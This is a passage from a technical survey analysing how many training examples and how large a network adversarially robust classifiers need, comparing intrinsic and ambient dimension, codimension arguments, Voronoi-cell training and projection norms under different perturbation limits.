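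At such values of k, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for real data sets. Even a 24-dimensional cube with sides of 2δ has 8.7 billion times the volume of a ball of radius δ, so covering it takes at least that many examples, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The cover condition is sufficient for robustness under any arrangement of the classes with reach r, but a particular data set may need far fewer examples.

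### Two parallel flats

The factor of two between the learners in Theorem 3 comes from comparing two sufficient conditions, so it might not reflect a real difference. In Theorem 4, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct data for which the difference is real. One class fills a k-dimensional cube, and the other fills an identical cube directly above it at distance 2, so r = 1.

Suppose the adversary lifts a point x of the lower cube by ε, straight towards the upper cube. The perturbation is at right angles to the cube. By Pythagoras' theorem, a training example at distance δ from x is at distance √(ε² + δ²) from the perturbed point q. The upper cube is 2 − ε away. The conditions are then:

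- for nearest neighbour, √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 2 − ε, which simplifies to δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε);
- for the ball learner, √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, which gives δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).

Neither learner works with a larger δ in the worst case. An example on the upper cube directly above q would be closer to q than any example of the right class, and q would lie outside every ball in which the second learner has a guarantee.

The first bound on δ is 2/√(1 + ε) times the second. Since the size of a cover is proportional to 1/δ^k, the ball learner needs

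(2/√(1 + ε))^k ≥ 2^(k/2)

times as many examples. At ε = 0.5 the ratio is 2.7 for k = 2 and about 129,000 for k = 24. Strictly, the ratio is a limit for cubes much wider than δ. On very small cubes, one example per class can satisfy both conditions.

The ratio in this result depends only on k and ε, because the ambient dimension cancels out. The full gap is therefore already present at codimension 1, the smallest that leaves room for two parallel cubes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the ball learner as "sample inefficient in high codimensions", but codimension matters in their separate theorems about the volume of the tube, not in this result.

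Theorem 4 also does not show that adversarial training needs exponentially many examples, because the ball learner may give any answer outside its balls and a real learning method is more constrained. Suppose the learner is still correct within distance 1 of each example but can use only linear classifiers. If no hyperplane would separate the two classes if the upper examples were moved straight down onto the lower cube, then some weighted average of the lower examples lies directly beneath some weighted average of the upper ones. These two averages are 2 apart, and the decision boundary must stay at least 1 away from both, so it must be the hyperplane midway between the cubes. That hyperplane classifies the whole tube correctly for every ε < 1.

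A classical formula for the probability that randomly labelled points are linearly separable shows that 2(k + 1) random examples are enough with probability one half. For k = 24, that is 50 examples, and 80 are enough with probability above 99.9%. These numbers are the same in any ambient dimension. If the cubes have sides of length 10 and ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour would need more than 10^23 examples for the same guarantee.

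### Linear and exponential costs

The data are the same for both learners in this comparison, so the difference in the number of samples needed comes from the range of classifiers each can produce. A linear learner chooses only among half-spaces, while nearest neighbour can produce almost any boundary. The guarantee in Theorem 3 covers every arrangement of classes with reach r.

Every learner needs a number of samples exponential in k for a family this large. The largest set of points on the manifold that are at least 2r apart has on the order of (volume)/(2r)^k points. If each point is labeled by a coin flip, a learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen. If the points are also equally likely and the learner has seen fewer than half of them, its expected error is at least 1/4. This argument uses no adversary, so the free shape of the boundary is enough to make the required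 sample size exponential in k. An adversary raises that size from order r^(−k) to at most order (r − ε)^(−k).

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) uses a more general measure of this richness, the fat-shattering dimension, which is a relative of the VC dimension that counts only labellings achieved with some margin γ. The paper bounds it for functions with Lipschitz constant L, whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. These functions are natural candidates for robust classifiers, because an output of absolute value at least 1 cannot change sign when the input moves less than 1/L. Their fat-shattering dimension is at most (L × diameter/γ)^D, where D is the doubling dimension of the data, the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-sized balls needed to cover any ball. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier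 from a high accuracy one* that, under mild conditions, a k-dimensional manifold of bounded curvature has a doubling dimension of order k at small scales. The richness of the family is therefore at most exponential in k, and this bound does not depend on d.

The linear and exponential costs are both consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, which ties the worst-case cost to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers. The VC dimension is of order k for half-spaces on a k-dimensional subspace and exponential in k for families that can separate arbitrary patches of a manifold.

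Głuch and Urbanke also show that the extra data needed for robustness need not be labelled. They start from a classifier that is accurate but perhaps not robust, and divide the data into random cells of diameter at most w. They give each cell the label that the original classifier assigns most often to unlabelled inputs in that cell. An attack can change the new classifier's output only if the perturbation reaches a cell boundary, which happens with probability at most ε(8D + 4)/w. If the gap between the classes is of order εD/α, the robust risk is at most twice the original error plus a term of order α. A gap proportional to k is a modest requirement compared with a sample size exponential in k. However, the method needs an unlabelled input in the same cell as each test input, and finding one takes, on average, as many draws as there are cells. The number of cells is still exponential in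 k, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of data.

### How large a network must be

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study the size of a robust classifier instead of the number of examples. They measure size by the number of weights in a ReLU network, where each hidden unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The network's inputs lie in a unit cube, with classes at least 2r apart.

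For ε below r/2, a network with about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly fit n training examples. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million weights. Robustness on new inputs can require far more. Li and colleagues construct a robust network with on the order of (r − ε)^(−d) weights for any two such classes, and they prove that a size exponential in d is sometimes necessary even when a hyperplane separates the classes.

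Their proof places a grid of about (1/2r)^(d−1) points, at least 2r apart, on a hyperplane in the middle of the cube. Each point then moves a tiny distance up or down, and its label records the direction. The hyperplane separates the classes, so an ordinary linear learner needs only on the order of d examples for a fixed target error. But an adversary can push every point back onto the hyperplane, where its height no longer indicates its label. A robust classifier must therefore store the label of nearly every grid point. These labels can form any of 2^((1/2r)^(d−1)) patterns, and a network with few weights cannot produce enough of them. Li and colleagues conclude that a robust network needs at least on the order of (2r)^(−(d−1)/6) weights.

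This does not contradict the linear cost of robust learning on a subspace, because some linear classifier was robust in that setting. In the grid construction, the only gap that a hyperplane can use is far smaller than ε.

For data on a k-dimensional manifold, Li and colleagues summarise their upper bound as exp(O(k)), but the theorem itself retains some dependence on d. The number of weights is at most about

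(√d/(r − ε))^(O(k log d))

under the ℓ∞ norm. With r and ε fixed, this grows more slowly than an exponential in d but faster than any power of d. The theorem also restricts the adversary to points on the manifold. It does not bound the size of a network that must withstand off-manifold perturbations, which make up most of the directions in the tube.

Their lower bound for manifolds is of order (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2), under a curvature condition that flat spaces and spheres satisfy. It is exponential in k when r is small enough, so exponential growth in k cannot be avoided in general. At k = 24 and d = 3,072, with inputs scaled between 0 and 1, the expression exceeds 1 only if r is below about 0.044. The bound therefore barely constrains networks for images unless the classes come very close together.

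Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a related bound for two concentric spheres in d dimensions, the inner one with radius r₁. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions on which it is linear. To classify the whole tube correctly, the network needs a number of regions that grows at least like √d·((r₁ + r)/(4(r − ε)))^((d−1)/2). The exponent contains the ambient dimension d, but it also equals k/2, because the spheres have intrinsic dimension k = d − 1. As ε approaches r, the gap between the tubes narrows, and the network needs more flat pieces to follow the curve between them.

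These network sizes count weights, not examples, and a lower bound on weights does not apply to a learner such as nearest neighbour, which stores its examples and uses no network. However, the grid construction also implies a lower bound on examples, by the coin-flip argument. Once the adversary has removed a grid point's displacement, any learner that has not seen the point must guess its label, so robust learning takes on the order of (1/2r)^(d−1) examples. The same construction on a k-dimensional grid, with one extra direction for the displacement, requires on the order of (1/2r)^k examples. Ordinary learning on these data needs a number of examples proportional to k, so requiring robustness can change the growth in k from linear to exponential.

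An upper bound on the number of weights gives a sample bound, because the VC dimension of ReLU networks is at most polynomial in the number of weights. The manifold result of Li and colleagues, combined with the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, therefore gives a sufficient number of examples that is again exponential in k when the adversary stays on the manifold. This does not show that gradient-based training would find the network. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, more than any fault in the training algorithms, explains the poor robust test accuracy of real networks. Their theorems are consistent with this conjecture, but the hard cases use labels that vary arbitrarily from one grid point to the next, and nobody has shown that the labels of natural images vary this way.

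### Entanglement of the classes

How much the labels vary along the manifold has a large effect on ordinary learning. In *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) define the entanglement of two classes as the number of connected pieces of hyperplane needed to separate them. They trained networks on artificial data, varying entanglement, k and d separately, and recorded how many examples each network needed to reach a set accuracy.

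One data set consisted of two intertwined spirals, with some versions wound more tightly than others. Kienitz and colleagues raised the intrinsic dimension by adding up to ten coordinates of random noise, and the ambient dimension by adding up to ten coordinates of zeros, then rotated the data. Each extra intrinsic dimension raised the number of examples needed by about 33 on the tightest spirals but had no measurable effect on the loosest. The zero coordinates had no measurable effect. Data with a staircase-shaped boundary showed a similar but weaker pattern, where each intrinsic dimension added about 3 examples for the simplest boundary and about 8 for the most complicated.

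Kienitz and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed depends mainly on entanglement and secondarily on k. That ranking depends on the ranges they tested, because the two quantities have different units. Going from the loosest to the tightest spirals added about 168 examples on average, and adding ten intrinsic dimensions added about 101. The evidence that the two factors interact is stronger. For the spirals, a regression that let the effect of k vary with the level of entanglement explained 88% of the variation, compared with 55% for one that did not.

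They found the same interaction in photographs of house-number digits (8 and 9, from SVHN) and of cats and dogs (from CIFAR-10). On the full data, 150 extra dimensions of noise raised the number of examples needed by roughly 4.5% of the training set. When they replaced the 90% of images nearest the class boundary with noisy copies of easier ones, the extra dimensions had no measurable effect.

These increases are far from exponential in k. One reason is that the added dimensions carried no information about the label, so the network only had to learn to ignore them. In the cover argument, the boundary may bend in all k directions. Low entanglement helps in much the same way as restricting the learner to linear classifiers, because a simple boundary leaves fewer possibilities to rule out. However, Kienitz and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks. The grid construction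 of Li and colleagues has the lowest possible entanglement, a single hyperplane, yet robust learning still requires exponentially many samples. For robust learning, the relevant quantity would be the complexity of the simplest boundary that avoids the whole tube, which can be much higher than the entanglement.

### Minimax rates on manifolds

The sample-size results above assume a gap between the classes. For overlapping classes, the rates of Zhang and colleagues for data that fill a d-dimensional cube suggest a conjecture for manifolds, that the rate is a statistical term with k instead of d in the exponent, plus a term that depends on ε. The recent minimax theorems come close to this conjecture but do not prove it.

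Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, prove a result of this form for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label. When error is measured by its maximum over all inputs, the best rate is the ordinary rate plus the largest change a perturbation can cause in the target function. A learner can attain this rate by starting from an optimal ordinary estimator. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) extends the analysis to average errors and permits perturbation sets with fewer than d dimensions. These smaller sets restrict the adversary but do not place the data on a manifold.

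For classification, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows a kind of low dimension in the labels, though not in the inputs. The probability of a label may be smoother in some coordinates than in others, with smoothness β_j (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives) in coordinate j. The sum of 1/β_j over all coordinates then replaces d in the statistical rate n^(−2/(2+d)) from the previous section. If 10 coordinates have smoothness 1 and another 90 have smoothness 90, the sum is 11 although d is 100. This fits what Kienitz and colleagues found, that uninformative dimensions add little to the number of samples needed. The adversarial part does not improve, because its order depends on the least smooth coordinate.

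If the learner knows the manifold, the projection argument also removes d from the problem in the curved case. Suppose every point within ℓ2 distance R of the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. The learner can then project each input to its nearest point on the manifold before classifying it. For ε < R, this turns any perturbation of length ε into an on-manifold perturbation of length at most εR/(R − ε). On a flat subspace, R is infinite and the radius stays at ε, as before. If R is 4ε, the radius grows by at most a third. Robust learning on a known manifold is therefore no harder than learning against an on-manifold adversary with a somewhat larger radius, in any ambient dimension. This argument does not determine how many examples a learner needs when it must also find the manifold from noisy data.

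## The codimension argument: how little of the tube the training balls fill

A nearest-neighbour classifier can be robust with a number of examples that does not depend on the ambient dimension d, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the same does not hold for adversarial training. They call high codimension "a key source of the pervasiveness of adversarial examples". The data manifold has k dimensions and the tube around it has d. Adversarial training fits the right labels only in balls around the training examples, and the share of the tube that these balls fill shrinks towards zero as the codimension d − k grows. The volume calculation is sound, but it does not show that robust learning needs more examples in higher dimensions, and another explanation fits the accompanying experiments better.

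### The share of the tube inside the balls

Theorem 5 of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bounds this share under the ℓ2 norm. Let V_m be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. The n training balls have a total volume of at most n·V_d·ε^d, since any overlap only reduces it. At each point of the manifold, the cross-section of the tube is a ball of radius ε in the d − k orthogonal directions. A flat piece of k-dimensional volume A therefore has a tube of volume at least A·V_(d−k)·ε^(d−k). Curvature changes this by a correction that shrinks as the codimension grows. Dividing the first volume by the second gives

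share covered ≤ (n·ε^k/A) · V_d/V_(d−k) ≈ (n·ε^k/A) · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2).

The PLANES test case consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares at distance 2, so k = 2, A = 800 and the reach r is 1. A grid of 450 training examples is a δ-cover with δ = 1. For k = 2 the ratio V_d/V_(d−2) is exactly 2π/d, so with ε = 1 the bound is about 3.5/d. The balls cover at most 29% of the tube at codimension 10 and 0.7% at codimension 500.

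The balls miss so much of the tube because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so almost all of the tube is nearly ε from the data. At codimension 500, half of the tube is more than 0.998 from the squares. At that distance, the cross-section of a training ball of radius 1 is a disc of radius about 0.05, and neighbouring training examples are 1.4 apart.

A high intrinsic dimension can also make coverage low, even when the codimension is small. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do a similar calculation for spheres, where the codimension is 1. With ε = 1, even 10^12 balls around points of a unit sphere in 50 dimensions cover less than 0.1% of the tube, because the sphere's intrinsic dimension is 49.

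### From volume to sample size

Theorem 6 concerns the reverse question of how many balls of radius 1 are needed to cover the whole tube of radius 1 around a k-dimensional cube with sides of length s. Comparing volumes again shows that the number is at least s^k·V_(d−k)/V_d, which is of order s^k·((d − k)/2π)^(k/2). For the two squares, this bound is about 127d, or 1,500 balls at codimension 10 and 64,000 at codimension 500, whereas 450 balls cover the squares themselves in any ambient dimension.

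Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this growth with the √d factor that Schmidt and colleagues found in the Gaussian model, but the resemblance is superficial. The √d factor came from an ℓ∞ adversary and noisy data, whereas Theorem 6 is about ℓ2 balls and noiseless data.

The dependence on d in Theorem 6 comes from giving the balls the same radius as the tube. With that radius, no finite number of balls centred on training examples covers the tube, even at codimension 1, because a point at height ε above the flat is within ε of only one point of the flat, the one directly beneath it. The theorem gives a finite number because its proof compares the volumes of the balls and the tube and does not use the positions of the centres.

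Suppose instead that the balls have radius ρ, slightly larger than ε. By Pythagoras' theorem, as in the previous section, every point of the tube away from the edges is within √(ε² + δ²) of some example in a δ-cover. The balls therefore cover the whole tube if δ = √(ρ² − ε²), and a grid with this δ has about

(s√k / (2√(ρ² − ε²)))^k

points. The ambient dimension has dropped out. With ρ = 1, a grid of 578 examples on the two squares covers the tube of radius 0.5, at codimension 1 or 500.

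The same formula explains the rate in Theorem 6. When ρ = ε, the balls can still cover most of the tube's volume, because a typical tube point is slightly less than ε from the flat. Its squared distance from the flat is less than ε² by an amount of order ε²/(d − k). Substituting this amount for ρ² − ε² gives a number of balls of order (d − k)^(k/2).

Making ρ larger than ε removes the ambient dimension d from the number of examples needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k. If the balls' radius ρ is 10% larger than the tube's radius ε, a cover with δ = 0.46ε is enough. This cover needs about 5 times as many examples as one with δ = ε when k = 2, and about 140 million times as many when k = 24.

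Slack is limited by the reach r, because balls larger than r around examples of different classes can overlap. The idealised ball learner from the previous section is correct out to r, so it has slack whenever ε < r. This is why its sample size on two parallel flats did not depend on the ambient dimension d. Sample size can depend on d only if ε is so close to r that no slack is left, or if training stops at radius ε and the learner may answer arbitrarily just outside. The second case matters because training and testing at the same ε is common. But real learners do not answer arbitrarily outside the training balls, and a linear classifier, for example, that is right on a few balls is usually right far beyond them.

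Głuch and Urbanke also use slack, in an example where the classes touch. Their data lie on two intersecting circles in d-dimensional space. When tested at radius αε, the classifier they construct has a robust risk of at most a constant times the sum of the best possible risk at radius ε, the error of the classifier they start from, and α. The ambient dimension d does not appear in this bound.

Adversarial training generates its perturbed inputs from examples it already has and gives each one the label of its original. Searching more directions therefore takes more computation, but it does not by itself require more labelled data. Haldar and colleagues overlook this when they, too, infer sample size from volume. They suggest that adversarial training needs more data because the perturbed inputs fill all d dimensions, and a representative sample of a d-dimensional set must be large.

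### Volume and the adversary's choice

Even if we knew exactly what share of the tube a classifier gets wrong, we would know little about its robust risk. That share is the error rate on points drawn at random from the tube, whereas an adversary picks the worst point within reach. Suppose a classifier is right at every point within 0.99 of the two squares and wrong everywhere else in the tube of radius 1. It is wrong on 1% of the tube at codimension 1 and on more than 99% at codimension 500, but at both codimensions its robust risk is zero at ε = 0.98 and 100% at ε = 1.

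Robust risk counts vulnerable data points rather than measuring volume. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory on this count and studies how it grows with the perturbation budget. The theory places all probability on the data manifold, so the empty volume around it has probability zero.

The volume of the data manifold itself does matter. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in d dimensions. They proved that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√d. They also trained several network architectures, which came close to this limit. But their data have intrinsic dimension d − 1, so the result is about large k and does not apply to a curve or a plane in a high-dimensional space.

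### The experiments on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the codimension argument on two artificial data sets to which they could add empty dimensions. CIRCLES has two concentric circles of radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. PLANES has the two squares, with training examples at the corners of a grid and test points at the centres of its cells. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and averaged the results over 20 training runs. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the gradient of the loss, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes up to 30 small steps.

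On CIRCLES, ordinarily trained networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew, with both attacks and with two optimisers. This happened because ordinary training does not control how a network responds to off-manifold changes. A lack of data cannot be the reason, since the circles were densely sampled, and the size of the training balls cannot be either, since ordinary training does not use any.

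PLANES is the relevant test for adversarial training. The networks were trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that keeps each perturbation inside an allowed ball, here of radius 1. They still failed at ε below 1, and at smaller ε as the codimension increased. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), summarises this with the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to the largest tested. It was 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500. The bound on the covered share of the tube fell about 40-fold between those codimensions.

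Uncovered volume is a poor explanation for that decline. Each test point is at distance 1 from the nearest training examples, on the edge of their balls. Any off-manifold perturbation therefore takes it outside every ball, whether the codimension is 1 or 500, even though the share of the tube that the balls cover changes with codimension.

On the denser grids, δ is 0.5 with 1,682 training examples and 0.25 with 6,498. By the Pythagorean argument, the training balls then contain every perturbation of a test point up to length 0.87 and 0.97 respectively, in any ambient dimension. A network that was correct throughout its training balls would have withstood all of these perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that the extra data clearly helped at low codimension but only slightly at high codimension. Many of the remaining errors were therefore probably inside the training balls, where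 adversarial training was meant to make the network correct.

The 2018 paper gives a possible reason. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the gradient of the adversarially trained network was close to zero near the data. PGD used part of its perturbation to move along the planes and stopped short of the decision boundary. FGSM and BIM, which ignore the size of the gradient, got further. The network had become robust to the attack used in training but less robust to others. This is a failure of optimisation, which more examples would not necessarily fix.

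Nearest neighbour made no errors on PLANES at any ε or codimension, with only 450 examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this as confirmation that it needs fewer examples, but the design of the data set probably explains much of the result. If both squares use the same grid, as the description suggests, each training example has a counterpart directly above or below it. The nearest-neighbour decision boundary is then the plane midway between the squares, which is the best boundary possible. One such pair would give the same boundary as all 225. If one grid were shifted by half a cell, an example of the wrong class would be directly opposite each test point, and nearest neighbour would fail for ε above 0.75.

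On MNIST, perturbations built to fool an adversarially trained network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbour kept 78% accuracy on them. An attack aimed at nearest neighbour succeeded, but the network withstood it.

### The direction of the attacks

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation on CIRCLES and the normal space, which contains all directions orthogonal to the circle at the attacked point. Most perturbations were within 10 degrees of the normal space, and they took this as support for the role of codimension. This result can be compared with the chance that a random direction falls within 10 degrees of the normal space, which is easy to calculate.

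| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 500, only one of the 501 directions runs along the circle, so random directions would lie close to the normal space. The attacks are less concentrated near it than random directions would be. At codimension 1, the attacks align with the normal direction far more than chance would predict, but that direction is radial and leads straight to the other class, so a perturbation that fools a sensible classifier would also point that way. The angles do not distinguish the radial direction from the empty dimensions, and only the empty dimensions matter for the codimension argument.

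### Training on Voronoi cells

If small balls were the problem, larger training regions should solve it. The 2019 method of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaces the ball around each training example with the example's Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that example than to any other. The cells fill the space, and when the data are dense, the cells are long in the off-manifold directions. In practice, the training attack checks only the 10 nearest examples from each of the other classes and stops when a step would bring the input closer to one of them than to the original example. The method does not need a value for ε.

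Replacing balls with cells raised the average accuracy on PLANES from 0.94 to 0.99 at codimension 10 and from 0.87 to 0.92 at codimension 500. The cells cover the entire tube at both codimensions, yet accuracy fell by 0.07 from the lower codimension to the higher, the same drop as with balls. This is probably the best evidence in either paper that uncovered volume does not cause the decline.

On MNIST the new method matched a standard adversarially trained network up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the radius used to train that network. At 0.4 the new method had 76.3% accuracy and the standard network had 2.6%. Their average accuracies were 0.81 and 0.67. Much of this gain came from the larger radius. Standard training with balls of radius 0.4 reached 0.76 after 150 epochs, although it lost some accuracy at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29.

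These scores come from FGSM and BIM alone, which are weak attacks by present standards. Current evaluations combine several stronger attacks, usually with random restarts. Huang points out that an attack can fail even when a damaging perturbation exists, because the gradients it follows lead in an unhelpful direction. This happened with PGD on PLANES. The 76.3% on MNIST is therefore an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and the true figure may be much lower. Stronger attacks could only lower the measured robustness of the ordinarily trained networks on CIRCLES, but they might change how steeply it falls with codimension.

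Later work has also used Voronoi cells for evaluation. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2023) restricts the adversary to points that are in an example's Voronoi cell and within ε of the example. This prevents the adversary from using real examples of another class when ε is large, but the paper does not test the codimension argument.

### Dimension and coverage in real images

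Later experiments confirm that ordinarily trained networks tend to become less robust as empty or redundant dimensions are added. Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST images, which raises d without changing any distance between images. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network shrank at first and then levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 12,288 to 307,200 coordinates, while the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed near 30. All the networks were 99% accurate, but those for larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks of the same size. Some of the increase in vulnerability would occur whatever the data, because the same ℓ∞ radius allows an ℓ2 length five times as great at the highest resolution as at the lowest.

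Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, showed that higher dimension does not force such a decline. When they enlarged MNIST images by a factor b, ordinarily trained classifiers became less robust. But they proved that if every classifier on the enlarged images has adversarial examples at radius bε with some probability, then every classifier on the original images has them at radius ε with the same probability. Enlarging the images therefore does not make the best possible classifier less robust. They also found CIFAR-10 far more vulnerable than MNIST images enlarged to a similar dimension, and attributed the difference to CIFAR-10's greater complexity.

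*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the empirical pattern to many architectures, including some designed for robustness. In all of them, adversarial examples became easier to construct as the input dimension rose. The trend is therefore unlikely to be limited to small networks or ordinary training, but we cannot tell from a trend across trained models whether more data would remove it.

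Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct test of coverage on real images in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They measured how far each test image was from its nearest training images, using the features computed by a network. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were less robust on test images farther from the training set. On MNIST, where most test images are close to training images, robustness was generally good, but slight changes in contrast and background brightness made the digits easy to attack while barely affecting accuracy. They attribute the problem to large intrinsic dimension, which leaves too few training examples to cover the manifold. Their evidence is partly correlational, and images far from the training set may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the gaps they describe lie between training examples along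 the manifold, and the number of examples needed to fill those gaps grows with k, not with the codimension.

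## Which perturbations bring the ambient dimension back

The codimension argument showed that the empty directions alone do not raise the number of examples a robust learner needs against an adversary with an ℓ2 limit. Under other limits, the ambient dimension d can matter even when the learner knows the data's subspace and projects onto it. Whether it does depends on how far the adversary can move the input's projection.

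### Perturbation size after projection

For data in a k-dimensional subspace V, a perturbation v affects a classifier g(Πx) only through its projection Πv, which is never longer than v in ℓ2 norm. For perturbations bounded in other norms, *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) measures the projected set by the ℓ2 distance from the origin to its farthest point. If the perturbations have ℓp norm at most ε, this distance is ε times the p→2 norm of Π, which is the largest ℓ2 length of Πv over vectors v of ℓp norm 1.

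This factor is 1 for ℓ2. For ℓ1 it is at most 1, because a vector's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. It can be as small as √(k/d), when V makes the same angle with every coordinate axis.

For ℓ∞ the factor is the ∞→2 norm, and a short calculation gives it a simpler form:

1. The length of Πv equals the largest inner product of v with any unit vector u in V.
2. For a fixed u, the best v with coordinates of size at most 1 takes the sign of u in every coordinate. The inner product is then the sum of the absolute coordinates of u, which is its ℓ1 norm.
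3. The ∞→2 norm of Π is therefore the largest ℓ1 norm of a unit vector in V.

The norm is at most √d, because a vector with coordinates of size at most 1 has length at most √d. It is at least √k, because the squared length of Πv averages k when the coordinates of v are random signs. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the same range.

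Two lines in a space of 3,072 dimensions are at opposite ends of this range, although both have intrinsic dimension 1. On the line along the first coordinate axis, the unit vector is (1, 0, …, 0), and its ℓ1 norm is 1. The adversary can change all 3,072 coordinates, but the projection keeps only the change to the first. On the all-ones line, each coordinate of the unit vector is 1/√3,072, and the ℓ1 norm is √3,072, or about 55. If the adversary changes every coordinate by the same amount, the perturbation lies along this line and the projection keeps all of it.

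Most subspaces are closer to the second case. The ℓ1 norm of a random unit vector is about √(2d/π), or 0.8√d, which is 44 at d = 3,072. For a random k-dimensional subspace, the average ∞→2 norm is at most about √(2d/π) + √k, by a standard inequality for Gaussian matrices. With k = 24, the norm is therefore roughly between 44 and 49. For a subspace spanned by 24 coordinate axes, the norm is 4.9.

In the Gaussian example on a subspace V, with intrinsic dimension k = 100 and a target risk of 2.3%, the averaging classifier needed 2 examples without an adversary. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ replaces the ℓ2 radius in the formula for n, where w is the weight vector. With ε = 0.03, if V is spanned by 100 coordinate axes, this effective radius is at most 0.3 and about 3 examples are enough for any d. If V is a random subspace, the effective radius is about 0.024√d, so the number of examples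 needed grows with d even though k stays at 100. The classifier needs about 14 examples at d = 3,072 and about 80 at d = 6,000. When d exceeds about 7,000, no number of examples is enough to reach the target.

The ∞→2 norm plays the same role for nonlinear classifiers, at least for small perturbations. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the ℓ∞ perturbation that most increases a loss function to first order. This perturbation moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign there, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The gradient of g(Πx) with respect to x always lies in V, so its ℓ1 norm is at most its ℓ2 norm times the ∞→2 norm of Π.

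### Sparse and spread-out directions

The ∞→2 norm is a maximum over V, so one spread-out direction is enough to make it large. Awasthi and colleagues illustrate this with three subspaces supported on the same s of the d coordinates. In the first, the basis vectors are spread over all s coordinates. In the second, they use separate, smaller groups of coordinates. In the third, all but one are very sparse, and the last is spread over all s. Measures of sparsity that add up the basis vectors' ℓ1 norms can give very different values for the first and third, but the ∞→2 norm does not depend on the choice of basis and is about √s for all three.

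For the same reason, the norm can overstate the adversary's strength. In the third subspace, the adversary can move an input by ε√s only along the spread-out direction. If the label does not depend on that direction, a classifier that ignores it faces a much weaker adversary. The norm therefore bounds the exposure of every classifier on V, while the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ gives the exact exposure of a particular linear classifier.

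Images have at least one such direction, overall brightness, which changes every pixel by the same amount. Any projection that preserves brightness therefore contains the all-ones direction and has the largest possible norm, √d. Awasthi and colleagues obtain lower values for CIFAR-10 after a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image by the strengths of wave patterns instead of by pixel values, so that uniform brightness is a single coordinate. They project each colour channel from 1,024 coordinates onto 200 dimensions and keep more than 99% of the signal. The resulting norms are between 19 and 21, where the minimum possible is √200 ≈ 14 and the maximum is √1,024 = 32. This reduction from the maximum, by a factor of about 1.6, applies to an adversary who can change each wave strength by ε, rather than each pixel.

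The ∞→2 norm also limits what a learner can recover from corrupted training data. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and an adversary changes every coordinate of every training input by up to ε. Ordinary principal component analysis is reliable only if ε is well below 1/√d, because larger changes can outweigh the data. Awasthi and colleagues give an algorithm that still finds a good projection if ε is well below 1/κ, where κ is the ∞→2 norm of a projection that fits the clean data well. With their illustrative value of κ = d^0.1, the two thresholds at d = 3,072 are about 0.018 and 0.45. They also prove that an error of order ε²κ² per input is unavoidable.

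### Perturbations that stay on the subspace

An on-manifold adversary must choose v in V. Under an ℓ2 limit, this restriction makes no difference for a classifier g(Πx), because the projection Π already removes the off-manifold part of any perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it weakens the adversary. On a line with unit vector u, every on-manifold perturbation is a multiple of u, so the adversary can move the input by at most ε divided by the largest absolute coordinate of u. For a random line at d = 3,072, this is about 15ε, compared with 44ε for an adversary who may leave the line and have the perturbation projected back onto it.

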